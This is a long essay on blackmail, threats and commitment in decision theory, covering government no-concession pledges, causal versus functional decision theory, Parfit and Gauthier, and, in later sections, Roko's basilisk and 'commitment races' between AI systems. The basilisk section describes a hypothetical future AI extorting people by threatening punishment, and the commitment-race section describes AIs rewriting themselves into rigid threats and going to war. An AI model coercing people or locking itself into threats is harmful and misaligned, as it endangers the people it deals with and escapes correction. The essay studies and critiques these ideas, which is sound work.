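Governments have the most experience of such pledges, because terrorists who take hostages repeatedly make demands of them. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain from it. If they take hostages, the government concedes or refuses.

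Sandler and Arce (2003) show in *Terrorism & game theory* that a government's pledge not to concede to terrorists works only under demanding conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge and must gain only from concessions. The government must know beforehand how much it would lose by refusing, and protection must be good enough to stop the terrorists from taking hostages at all. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

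Many pledges not to concede fail because a government makes them without knowing whom the terrorists will seize, and it may regret them if the hostages are important enough. The United States had a policy of not negotiating, but in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three Americans, Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen. Israel had a similar policy, but was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren taken hostage at Maalot in May 1974.

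A company's promise not to pay for stolen information may be tested in the case where the company is most likely to break it. Suppose the company would lose 20 if a thief published an ordinary file and 100 if he published one exceptional file. With the ordinary files in mind, the company can easily promise not to pay a ransom of 30. But a thief who knows what he is looking for will take the exceptional file, and paying would then cost the company less than letting him publish it.

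A pledge also does little to deter people who benefit from being refused. Hostage-takers may want publicity for their cause, or martyrdom, and someone who steals a file may want to be famous for releasing it. If publishing brought the threatener 10 in satisfaction instead of costing him 10, he would finish 5 ahead after a refusal, so he would make the threat even if he were sure the target would never pay.

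The condition about protection matters because even partial protection lets a less convincing refusal deter a thief. If the government could stop every attack, it would never have to keep its pledge. Suppose instead that half of all attempts to steal the file fail, after costing the thief 5. He then makes 20*p* − 10 on an average attempt, so he needs a 50 per cent chance of payment from the target to break even, instead of 37.5 per cent.

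Sandler and Arce say that stopping governments from breaking a pledge not to concede would take something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding. Either would make the pledge more believable by removing the freedom to make exceptions. A rule strict enough to have prevented the arms deals would also have forbidden Israel from offering prisoners in exchange for the children held at Maalot.

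## Whether it is rational to refuse once the threat has arrived

Suppose the target has none of these devices. She will face no penalty if she pays, she expects no later threats, and she has received a letter from someone who has bound himself to publish the file if she refuses. She would lose 30 by paying and 100 by refusing, so paying seems clearly better. But if the threatener chose her because he expected her to reason this way, her reasoning led to the threat. Some decision theorists conclude that she should refuse even after the letter has arrived.

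### Two theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best, given how things already stand. By the time the target reads the letter, the threatener has already copied the file and committed himself. She cannot change either fact, so under CDT she should pay, because paying is the smaller loss. Backward induction assumes that every player chooses this way.

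Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, gives the opposite answer. On this view, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048 to get 7336. Neither affects the other, but it would be silly to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stayed the same.

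A threatener who can predict the target well has something like a model of how she decides. Under functional decision theory, she should ask which answer would be better for her if both she and the model gave it, rather than imagine herself refusing while the model pays. If both would pay, he threatens her and she loses 30, but if both would refuse, he probably never writes. This reasoning doesn't require her to believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

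### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply both theories to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, costing each of them $1 million. When the program starts, it notifies the target, and only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours can stop it. Since the blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate himself, he starts the program only if he predicts that the target will pay, and his predictions are always right.

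Carl, who follows CDT, reasons that the program is already running and that $1,000 is much less than $1 million, so he pays. The blackmailer can predict this reasoning, so he knows Carl is a safe target.

Fiona, who follows FDT, reasons that if her procedure is to pay when she receives such a letter, the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If her procedure is to refuse, he never starts it and she loses nothing. Her procedure is therefore to refuse, and she never receives a letter.

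FDT gives a stranger result when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose he would always threaten Fiona if she were a payer, and would threaten her 0.09 per cent of the time if she were a refuser. Being a refuser then costs her $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she would lose as a payer. So she refuses even if she receives a letter, and loses $1 million to avoid paying $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1 per cent, she would pay, so FDT does not require refusing every threat.

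The main argument for Fiona's refusal is that Carl would have liked to refuse too. Before any threat, he would pay for a device that bound him to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if bound, without paying for a device. They also find it odd that, by CDT's standards, Carl should stop using CDT before he next meets a blackmailer. They think that using a correct theory of rational choice should be rational by that theory's own standards.

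### How good the prediction has to be

The file game shows how much depends on the threatener's skill. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability *r*, whichever kind of target he faces. He threatens only the targets he expects to pay, and he always publishes if they refuse. A target with a policy of paying receives a threat with probability *r* and loses 30*r* on average. A target with a policy of refusing receives one only when he makes a mistake, and loses 100(1 − *r*). Refusing is the better policy if

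100(1 − *r*) < 30*r*,

which means that *r* must be above 100/130, or about 0.77.

If *r* is 0.9, payers lose 27 on average and refusers lose 10, but if *r* is 0.6, payers lose 18 and refusers lose 40. A CDT target would use these averages to decide whether to buy a commitment device in advance, but would ignore them and pay once the letter arrived. An FDT target would still follow the policy with the lower average loss after the letter arrived.

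For a demand of *D*, the threshold is 100/(100 + *D*), so it falls as the demand rises. An FDT target would refuse a demand for 95 from anyone who predicted correctly more than about 51 per cent of the time, but would refuse a demand for 1 only from someone who was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

A threatener can be right about most of his targets without being a good predictor in this sense. If 80 per cent of hospitals pay, a gang that threatens every hospital it breaks into will be right about four in five. But it can't tell which hospitals will refuse, so a policy of refusing doesn't protect a single hospital from the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a prediction based on a model of someone's reasoning from a statistical correlation, and FDT gives weight only to the first. If the gang is sure to publish after a refusal, a hospital that follows FDT and decides only for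 itself would pay.

That changes if many hospitals decide in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of ten voters who will each receive $1 million if all of them spend $1,000 to vote. If all ten follow FDT and know it, each treats the decision as the whole group's, and votes. Similarly, suppose 70 per cent of hospitals use one decision procedure and the rest always pay. If that procedure refuses, only 30 per cent of hospitals pay. A committed threatener in the file game needs 37.5 per cent to pay, so he stops threatening any of them. But hospital boards have different lawyers, insurers and finances, and it's doubtful that many of them reason similarly enough for this to work.

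### Retro blackmail

A defender of CDT could reply that Carl's problem is easy to fix. CDT tells him to become someone who refuses if he would gain by it, so he needs only to do so in time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which this doesn't work.

An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cause a crash unless the system pays him $100 million. The crash would cost him and the system $150 million each, so he will release the virus only if he is confident of being paid. If the system follows CDT and knows that he is about to steal its source code, it will first rewrite itself to refuse, because he will then see from the code that threatening it is pointless.

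In the version called retro blackmail, the researcher already has the system's original code. The system then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the system will take it.

The system reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy the researcher is studying. If the copy leads him to expect a refusal, he won't release the virus, whether or not the system rewrites itself to refuse. If the copy leads him to expect payment, he will release it, and the system will lose $100 million by paying or $150 million by refusing. Rewriting itself therefore can't help and may cost the system $50 million, so it leaves itself unchanged. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from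 making the change.

An agent that followed FDT would notice that the copy was reasoning the same way. If the agent rewrote itself, so would the copy, and the researcher would expect a refusal. Soares and Fallenstein also show that an agent that chose the general policy with the best causal effects, instead of choosing single acts, would resist ordinary blackmail of this kind but still give in to retro blackmail.

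The case relies on a perfect prediction from a complete copy of the agent's code. A threatener who has read an executive's old emails knows much less about her, and he may have been unable to foresee a decision she makes today.

### Gauthier, Parfit and the Cold War

Philosophers had an earlier version of this argument about nuclear weapons. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, traces it to strategists in the 1950s who accepted that fighting a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could be rational.

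The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a paradox of deterrence. A country has good reason to intend to retaliate if attacked, because the intention may prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds to the destruction. A rational leader therefore can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because she knows she would have no reason to do it once attacked.

Kavka made the same point with a puzzle about a toxin. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the afternoon and don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. But it's hard to form the intention if you know that you will have no reason to drink. Likewise, it's hard for the target in the file game to form an intention to refuse if they know that they will have no reason to refuse once the threat has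 arrived.

David Gauthier tried to solve the problem by arguing that carrying out the intention could be rational. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and could return it next week, but he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he would gain nothing by keeping his word. If he considers only the effects of each act, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour sees this, and both harvest alone. Gauthier argues that the farmer should judge whole courses of action. Promising sincerely and then helping is the best course he can choose, which gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

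Derek Parfit accepted that it may be rational to acquire a disposition like this but denied that acting on it must then be rational. In his example from *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), two men live on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One always carries out his threats and uses a bomb to try to enslave the other. The other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, which he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

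Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit therefore changed the story so that ignoring threats had already saved the man's life once. Gauthier's revised test implies that the man should still keep the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach, which Parfit thought absurd. Gauthier could say instead that a disposition must be beneficial at the time of acting, but he would then lose his argument for keeping a promise that one could safely break.

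Another of Parfit's examples separates the disposition from the act more clearly. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to believe that this is rational too.

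*On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* agrees with Parfit that Gauthier's argument doesn't rule out "rational irrationality". It also rejects the idea that an intention is a binding promise to oneself. Andreou discusses a less demanding idea, that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. A target who had decided to refuse might then reasonably not reconsider, though this is harder to defend when the stakes are 100.

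Gauthier came to treat threats and promises differently. According to Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Gauthier later held that one should follow a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having committed to it. The farmer passes this test because exchanging help is better than harvesting alone. A target who committed to refusing and was threatened anyway fails it, because she would lose 100 by keeping to her plan but would have paid only 30 if she had never made it.

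### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz revives Parfit's side of the argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his reasons for rejecting their theory.

Schwarz begins with a case in which someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. The victim can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells him to refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but he is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

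A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. The formula for *r* supports this. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the victim should refuse only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate, but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusal if the rate is low enough. No human blackmailer could predict that well. Schwarz also admitted that neither side could prove its judgment about the case from premises the other accepts.

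Schwarz's readers brought him another reply from LessWrong, that the victim can't be sure he is real. He might be the version of himself that the blackmailer imagines when predicting his response, in which case refusing would prevent the threat. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz's second objection is that whether FDT agents do better depends on whom one compares. In the file game with *r* at 0.9, refusers lose 10 on average and payers lose 27. But among targets who have received a letter, refusers lose 100 and payers lose 30. Yudkowsky and Soares use the first comparison. Schwarz prefers to judge agents by how well they do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it, but concedes that he can't prove this test is right.

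Schwarz argues that even over a whole life, whether people who follow functional decision theory (FDT) do better than others depends on their environment, since someone might set out to punish them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, and claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when outcomes depend on what an agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz thinks they chose this definition of fairness to suit their own theory. A defender of causal decision theory could say that blackmail is unfair too, because the outcome depends partly on a threat that the target can no longer prevent.

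Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a man who follows CDT. One commenter objected that the father's choice couldn't have been the same, since the father's existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe the choice was the same.

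His third objection is that FDT relies on suppositions that nobody knows how to evaluate. If the target's decision procedure in fact outputs "pay", supposing that it outputs "refuse" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to 3159. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, including that the threatener would leave her alone and that he would threaten her twice. It is also unclear what else she should imagine changing, such as the procedure's answers to other problems.

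Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They note that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others will predict them. They also deny that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. They argue that if the world is deterministic, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she too decides by imagining herself performing others.

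This objection is more serious for FDT as a general theory than for the file game. The threshold of 0.77 can be calculated just by comparing targets who pay with targets who refuse, and both kinds can exist. Schwarz himself asks why FDT doesn't have agents suppose that they are the kind of person who refuses, since that supposition isn't impossible.

### Pride

Schwarz agrees that it can be useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, and suggests a simpler way of becoming one. Under CDT, a man so proud that he would rather be exposed than give in should refuse, and blackmailers who know him will leave him alone. Schwarz says he would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about more than its own interests.

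Pride works like the penalties for paying in the previous section, except that the target can't pay anyone to cancel it. A proud target refuses however well the threatener predicts her choice. If a gang threatens everyone, she refuses and loses her privacy without having deterred anything, while an FDT target deciding for herself would pay. The proud target doesn't regret refusing, because she prefers exposure to giving in. One of Schwarz's commenters objected that changing what an agent wants in order to improve its behaviour blurs the difference between goals and strategies. That objection matters to someone using these cases to compare decision theories, but probably not to someone who just wants to stop receiving threats.

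### Refusal as a commitment

Schmied suggests in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that the two sides are answering different questions. Both sides agree that it would be good to commit to refusing before a reliable predictor decides whether to make a threat. One could therefore make a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. A person who had done this would act as FDT recommends, without having to claim that refusing was rational once the threat had arrived. Schmied would leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and use "commitment theory" for the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

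This is close to Parfit's position, and it explains why the advice seems sensible beforehand and terrible once the letter arrives. It also makes retro blackmail less worrying for people because, in Schmied's view, almost nobody has studied people's earlier selves closely enough to predict whether they would make the commitment.

It is unclear whether anyone could keep such a commitment. Schmied considers a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a predictor has put a bomb in one of two boxes because it expected the chooser to take the other. The other box would only cover his living room in glitter. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, so someone who had made the general commitment would have to take the bomb and burn to death. Schmied thinks it is an open question whether a person could do this. Kavka's puzzle raises the same doubt about a target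 who has committed to refusing and must now let the file go online.

One reader of the LessWrong post complained that the proposal gives up the argument worth winning, which is about what "rational" means. Another thought that the rational procedure to adopt doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied disagreed and said he thinks the FDT camp is right that refusing is the correct act, but has explained this badly.

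### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene gives the most developed defence of judging refusal by its results. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who has to decide what to vary in the experiment. One could vary the act by taking targets who have already received a letter and having some pay and others refuse. Those who paid would lose 70 less. Or one could vary the theory by giving targets different decision theories before the threatener makes his predictions and adding up their losses afterwards. Those given a theory that favours refusal would lose less whenever *r* was above 0.77.

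Greene favours the second experiment as a test of rationality. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all stop people from getting what they want, but it would be strange if being rational did too. Someone who shares Schwarz's intuition about the $1 payment may reply that by the time the target has to choose an act, it is too late for her to choose a theory.

The drug comparison answers Schwarz's point about people who punish FDT. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu drug, the patients on the placebo would do better, but this wouldn't show that the drug was ineffective. Greene therefore excludes cases where rewards depend on the name of an agent's theory. Blackmail by a predictor is still a fair test, because the blackmailer cares only whether the target will pay.

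Greene also excludes predictions made before the agent existed, since no theory the agent adopted could have influenced them. It is therefore unclear whether retro blackmail would count, because the code the researcher studies may have been fixed before the system could choose anything. Greene finds none of the older theories of this type fully satisfactory. He mentions FDT as a possible solution to one of their problems, but leaves open whether it succeeds.

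## Threats that work only on people who know of them

A target has to choose between paying and refusing only once she knows about the demand. If the threat would be harmless had she never heard of it, news of it is an infohazard. Bostrom calls this a commitment hazard, which he defines as a risk that obtaining information will make someone less able to commit credibly to a course of action. His first example is blackmail. A blackmailer can pressure his target only if she knows about him and believes that he has something damaging.

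His second example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who could prove that he wouldn't swerve would win, because the other would rather lose than crash. He could do this by wearing a blindfold, which stops him from seeing how close the other car is and so from reliably swerving at the last moment. An opponent who sees the blindfold has good reason to give way.

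The blindfolded driver is the one making the threat, so ignorance can help the person making a threat as well as the target. In another of Bostrom's cases, a nuclear power threatens to create a crisis that might get out of control, because this threat is easier to believe than a threat to attack outright. But it works only while the outcome of a crisis is uncertain. If the enemy thought the country knew how a crisis would end, the enemy could infer that the country would start one only if it expected a safe ending.

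### Avoiding the message

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a threat doesn't work if it can't reach the person it is meant for. A child crying too loudly to hear "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" is immune to it. Criminals can't tell a witness in custody what false testimony to give if their instructions can't reach him. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalled that British and American diplomats had trouble threatening the Iranian leader Mossadegh in the early 1950s. Mossadegh reportedly wore pyjamas and wept, and the diplomats weren't sure he understood them.

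Never opening letters protects a target only if the threatener knows she doesn't open them, just as being unable to pay protects her only if he knows she can't. Otherwise he may take her silence for a refusal and carry out his threat to publish. Schelling therefore thought that people who can't receive threats should make this obvious. Soldiers facing a riot, for example, should avoid eye contact, ignore the jeers and keep moving, so the crowd can see they aren't taking in its threats.

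Blocking some of the messages can be worse than blocking none. Suppose a hospital with the payoffs of the file game pays every demand it reads, but its spam filter stops half of them. A committed threatener needs a 37.5 per cent chance of payment, so he keeps sending demands, and the hospital loses an average of 65 per threat instead of 30. If the filter stopped 70 per cent and threateners knew it, they would have no reason to continue. But they could telephone instead, or post the demand on a public website where patients and journalists would see it.

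A hospital that blocks threats may also block warnings, such as a message from a researcher who has found its records online. Until it learns of a theft, it can't close the gap in its security or tell its patients. It could ask an outsider to read the messages and pass on news of a theft, but not the price or the payment instructions. To be deterred, threateners would still have to know about this arrangement and believe that the hospital couldn't bypass it.

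The secret ballot keeps information from the threatener instead of from the target. A voter can hear a threat but can't prove afterwards how he voted, so the threatener can't make punishment depend on whether he obeyed. Schelling stressed that the secrecy has to be compulsory, because a voter who could choose to reveal his vote could be forced to do so. A secret ballot might protect members of a committee that votes on whether to publish dangerous research. It doesn't help against a demand for money, since the threatener knows whether he has received it.

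### Roko's basilisk

An idea is harder to avoid than a letter because people can't easily forget it. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat that supposedly endangered anyone who thought about it. The post was about a future superintelligent AI that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection, a goal Yudkowsky had proposed under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could prevent a lot of suffering and death.

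According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko suggested that a future AI might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected this would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. It would have no reason to punish people who had never heard of the problem. But giving more out of fear would show that the threat worked, which would make the AI more likely to use it. Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

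Roko's post argued against building an AI with that goal, though readers often mistake it for an appeal for donations. He wanted an AI that couldn't punish people for doing too little to help. He also proposed a way out for worried donors, described in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the world. A donor could buy a lottery ticket, firmly resolve to give away any winnings, and so donate a fortune in at least one branch.

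The name came later, from a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that harms anyone who sees it.

### What the argument needs

The AI must be willing and able to punish people. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI with humane values would never torture anyone for failing to help build it. Later versions of the argument avoid this objection by imagining an AI that cares about its own existence instead. If those people had died, the AI would have to punish simulated copies of them, but RationalWiki objects that the information needed to make accurate copies would no longer exist. Even a threat to punish a perfect copy would frighten only people who regarded the copy's suffering as their own.

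The AI must also have a reason to carry out the threat. By the time it exists, people have already given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use up resources without changing the past, so an AI that followed CDT wouldn't do it. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that, like FDT, considers links between decisions even when neither causes the other.

An example from the Alignment Forum involves Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a program that someone will run in the future. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice has read his code and is certain that someone will run it, she knows about the threat before he runs. Bob's code can therefore influence her even though his actions come too late to do so.

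Nobody has read the code of Roko's AI. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. A frightened reader is reacting to an AI they have imagined, and what a real AI later does can't change what they imagined. The real AI would do best to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

People would also have to know what the AI wanted. Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* compares the thought experiment with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. A standard reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish the believers. A rival AI might likewise punish everyone who had helped the first one. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that disputes LessWrong's consensus, argues that this rivalry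 is unlikely to protect anyone, because AIs able to compete this way could probably also reach an agreement.

### Ignoring the threat

Even if all these conditions held, the threat would be pointless against someone who was going to ignore it. In his first response to Roko, Yudkowsky said that the obvious policy was to accept mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignore all attempts at blackmail. An AI that knew someone would follow this policy would gain nothing by planning to punish them, and the punishment would use up resources. Unlike ignorance, the policy still protects people after they have heard of the threat.

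A policy of refusal protects an individual only if the threatener can tell people apart. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 from each person who helps because of the threat, and loses 1 by punishing each person who knew of it and didn't help. If it has to treat everyone alike, the threat is worth making as long as about one person in a thousand gives in. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that some people are deeply frightened by the idea, and that nobody can be sure of being different enough from them to escape. But an AI that could reconstruct people well enough to punish them could probably also work out which of them would never have given in.

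The post also suggests that the AI could lose less by carrying out the threat in only a small share of the possible worlds it might inhabit. It would then be worthwhile to threaten people who were only slightly likely to give in, but not people who would certainly refuse, since the AI would still lose a little and gain nothing.

Another worry is that some readers learn about the policy of ignoring such threats only after they have begun to take one seriously. FDT's argument for refusing doesn't require an earlier commitment, so on that view they aren't too late. But they still have to be people who really would refuse, and a terrified person may not be able to become one just by deciding to.

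A target may even benefit from being much less intelligent than the AI. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that people have the advantage if an AI can predict them perfectly but they can't predict it, because the AI can see their commitments and they can't see the AI's. The essay still describes it as unclear whether better prediction generally favours the threatener or the target.

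Some people hope instead that powerful minds would share a norm against such threats. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that humans may be too simple for the norm to cover. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a post about such norms, suspected that more powerful agents would care less about cooperating, although they might be unsure how their power compared with that of others. The case for ignoring the threat is stronger because it doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill.

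Nobody has turned that case into a general proof. According to the Alignment Forum, no one has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail or shown that theories like Yudkowsky's give in to blackmail. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say people are safe. That seems too demanding, because one could ask for the same proof about an AI that punished everyone who helped build it.

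### The deletion

Roko mentioned in the post that someone at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded had already had terrible nightmares about being punished in this way. Yudkowsky replied partly in capital letters and called Roko an idiot. Within about four hours he deleted the post and the discussion, saying it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He then banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years.

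Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed Roko's version. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had immediately published it. He also feared that some unknown variant might work, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. But he admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish and, according to RationalWiki, called the deletion "a huge mistake".

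Roko left the site and wrote a few months later that he wished he had never come across any of the ideas that led to the post. He has since discussed the basilisk publicly, including in a debate titled *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*.

The ban provoked an attempt at coercion, but Yudkowsky didn't give in. RationalWiki reports that one user threatened to email right-wing bloggers whenever a moderator censored a post, hoping to help a harmful regulation pass and so make a global catastrophe slightly more likely.

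The ban also drew attention to the idea. LessWrong's users couldn't explain the argument or say why they rejected it, so RationalWiki was the main source on it for several years. Its editors took the deletion as a sign that the users believed Roko, and others repeated this. The Alignment Forum says none of the outlets making this claim had evidence for it beyond the deletion and the ban. In 2014 Slate called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic xkcd mentioned it.

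In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one user complained that Yudkowsky's reaction had spread the idea and damaged the site's reputation. Another pointed out that a position scattered across old comments was less convincing than a well-presented article, even a misleading one. More than a decade after the deletion, Felton's *Roko's Basilisk* (2025) still advertised the idea as a "banned" thought experiment that readers might regret reading about.

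The post would probably have reached fewer people if Yudkowsky had left it alone, since LessWrong's users usually voted down far-fetched arguments and forgot them. Bostrom warns that trying to conceal an idea can lead an adversary to infer that it is valuable. But one case can't show that deletion generally fails, because few people hear about a deletion that works. If a moderator had quietly asked Roko to remove the post, the request might have attracted no attention.

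### Whether to discuss such threats openly

Yudkowsky's main argument for silence was that a reader of such an idea has nothing to gain and may have something to lose. He thought experts shouldn't even explain why a particular version fails, since someone might then repair it. He broke this rule in 2014, with some reluctance, to correct what people were saying about him. The nightmares are a separate reason for care, because even an unsound argument can distress people.

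People who favour caution also point out that publication is hard to reverse, and that anyone who thinks an idea is safe can publish it, however many others disagree. The less cautious side may also have an advantage in public debate because, as in biosecurity, the people with the strongest reasons for silence often can't state them without describing the idea.

Supporters of open discussion doubt that secrecy would keep anything useful from a superintelligent AI. People have threatened one another with torture for thousands of years, and an AI could surely work out the idea for itself. It could also make simpler threats, since most people would fear harm to their family more than harm to a simulation. And if threats from future AI systems are a real danger, a small, closed group is less likely to find a defence than a large one.

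These arguments answer the fear of giving an AI ideas better than they answer Yudkowsky's concern, which was that readers might become vulnerable by understanding a threat, even if the AI had already thought of it. Silence can protect readers who haven't heard of the threat, but those who have need to know why they can ignore it. LessWrong's ban made that explanation harder to find while the argument behind the threat spread elsewhere.

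Warnings are an obvious compromise, and *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* begins with a warning that it is only for people who already doubt they can safely ignore the basilisk. But warnings also make people curious, as Felton's headline shows. It would be safer to teach the general policy without the examples. A person can resolve to ignore threats from hypothetical future agents without studying any of them, just as a hospital can decide not to pay ransoms before it receives a demand. Someone who thinks they have found a version that works despite this policy could show it privately to a few people who disagree about the danger before deciding whether to publish it.

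## What happens when both sides commit

A target's commitment to refuse protects her only if the threatener takes it into account, and he can commit to ignoring it. In the file game, suppose he writes a program that will publish the file on Friday unless 30 has arrived, and gives up the power to stop it. The target has already bet 95 that she won't pay, with an institution that never cancels a bet. Neither knows what the other has done. On Friday, paying would cost her 125 and refusing would cost her 100, so she refuses and the program publishes the file. She ends at −100 and he ends at −15, the worst of the game's four endings for both.

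The problem arises when a side commits without checking the other's policy. A threatener can check the target's policy before making a threat, or make the threat regardless. The table lists the target's payoff first.

| | Target pays if threatened | Target refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener checks, and threatens only targets who will pay | −30, +25 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens without checking | −30, +25 | −100, −15 |

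The target does best to refuse everyone if the threatener will check her policy before making a threat, and to give in if he won't. Each side therefore wants to fix its own policy first and leave the other to adapt. If both commit, she refuses and he puts the file online.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, described this as a general hazard for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents don't care how their present options came about, including whether someone's malice produced them. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

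Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies its opponent and discovers a commitment will adapt to it. It therefore has a reason to commit before it studies anything, which is when it is most likely to choose badly. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. They have adopted slightly different formulas for a fair division, so when they meet years later, each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying, and they go to war.

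To the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI could just change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make herself do it. He hopes that any AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much damage, but he doesn't count on it. He also isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

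The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until it is too late. To avoid a clash, each could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But both have a reason to leave the clause out, because an AI that knows its rival has one can demand more and wait for the rival to back down.

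### Whether anything favours the target

Samin (2024) argues in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that threatening an agent that follows logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, is never a good idea. Such an agent responds the same way no matter who committed first. If the target refuses everyone, a threatener who doesn't check gets −15, when he could have had 0 by checking.

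A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that the threatener can use the same argument. Against a threatener who never checks, a target who refuses gets −100 when she could have had −30, so she should have paid. Each side can say that the other should adapt. The commenter accepted that targets might have an advantage because they could cooperate with one another, but thought threateners might have advantages too.

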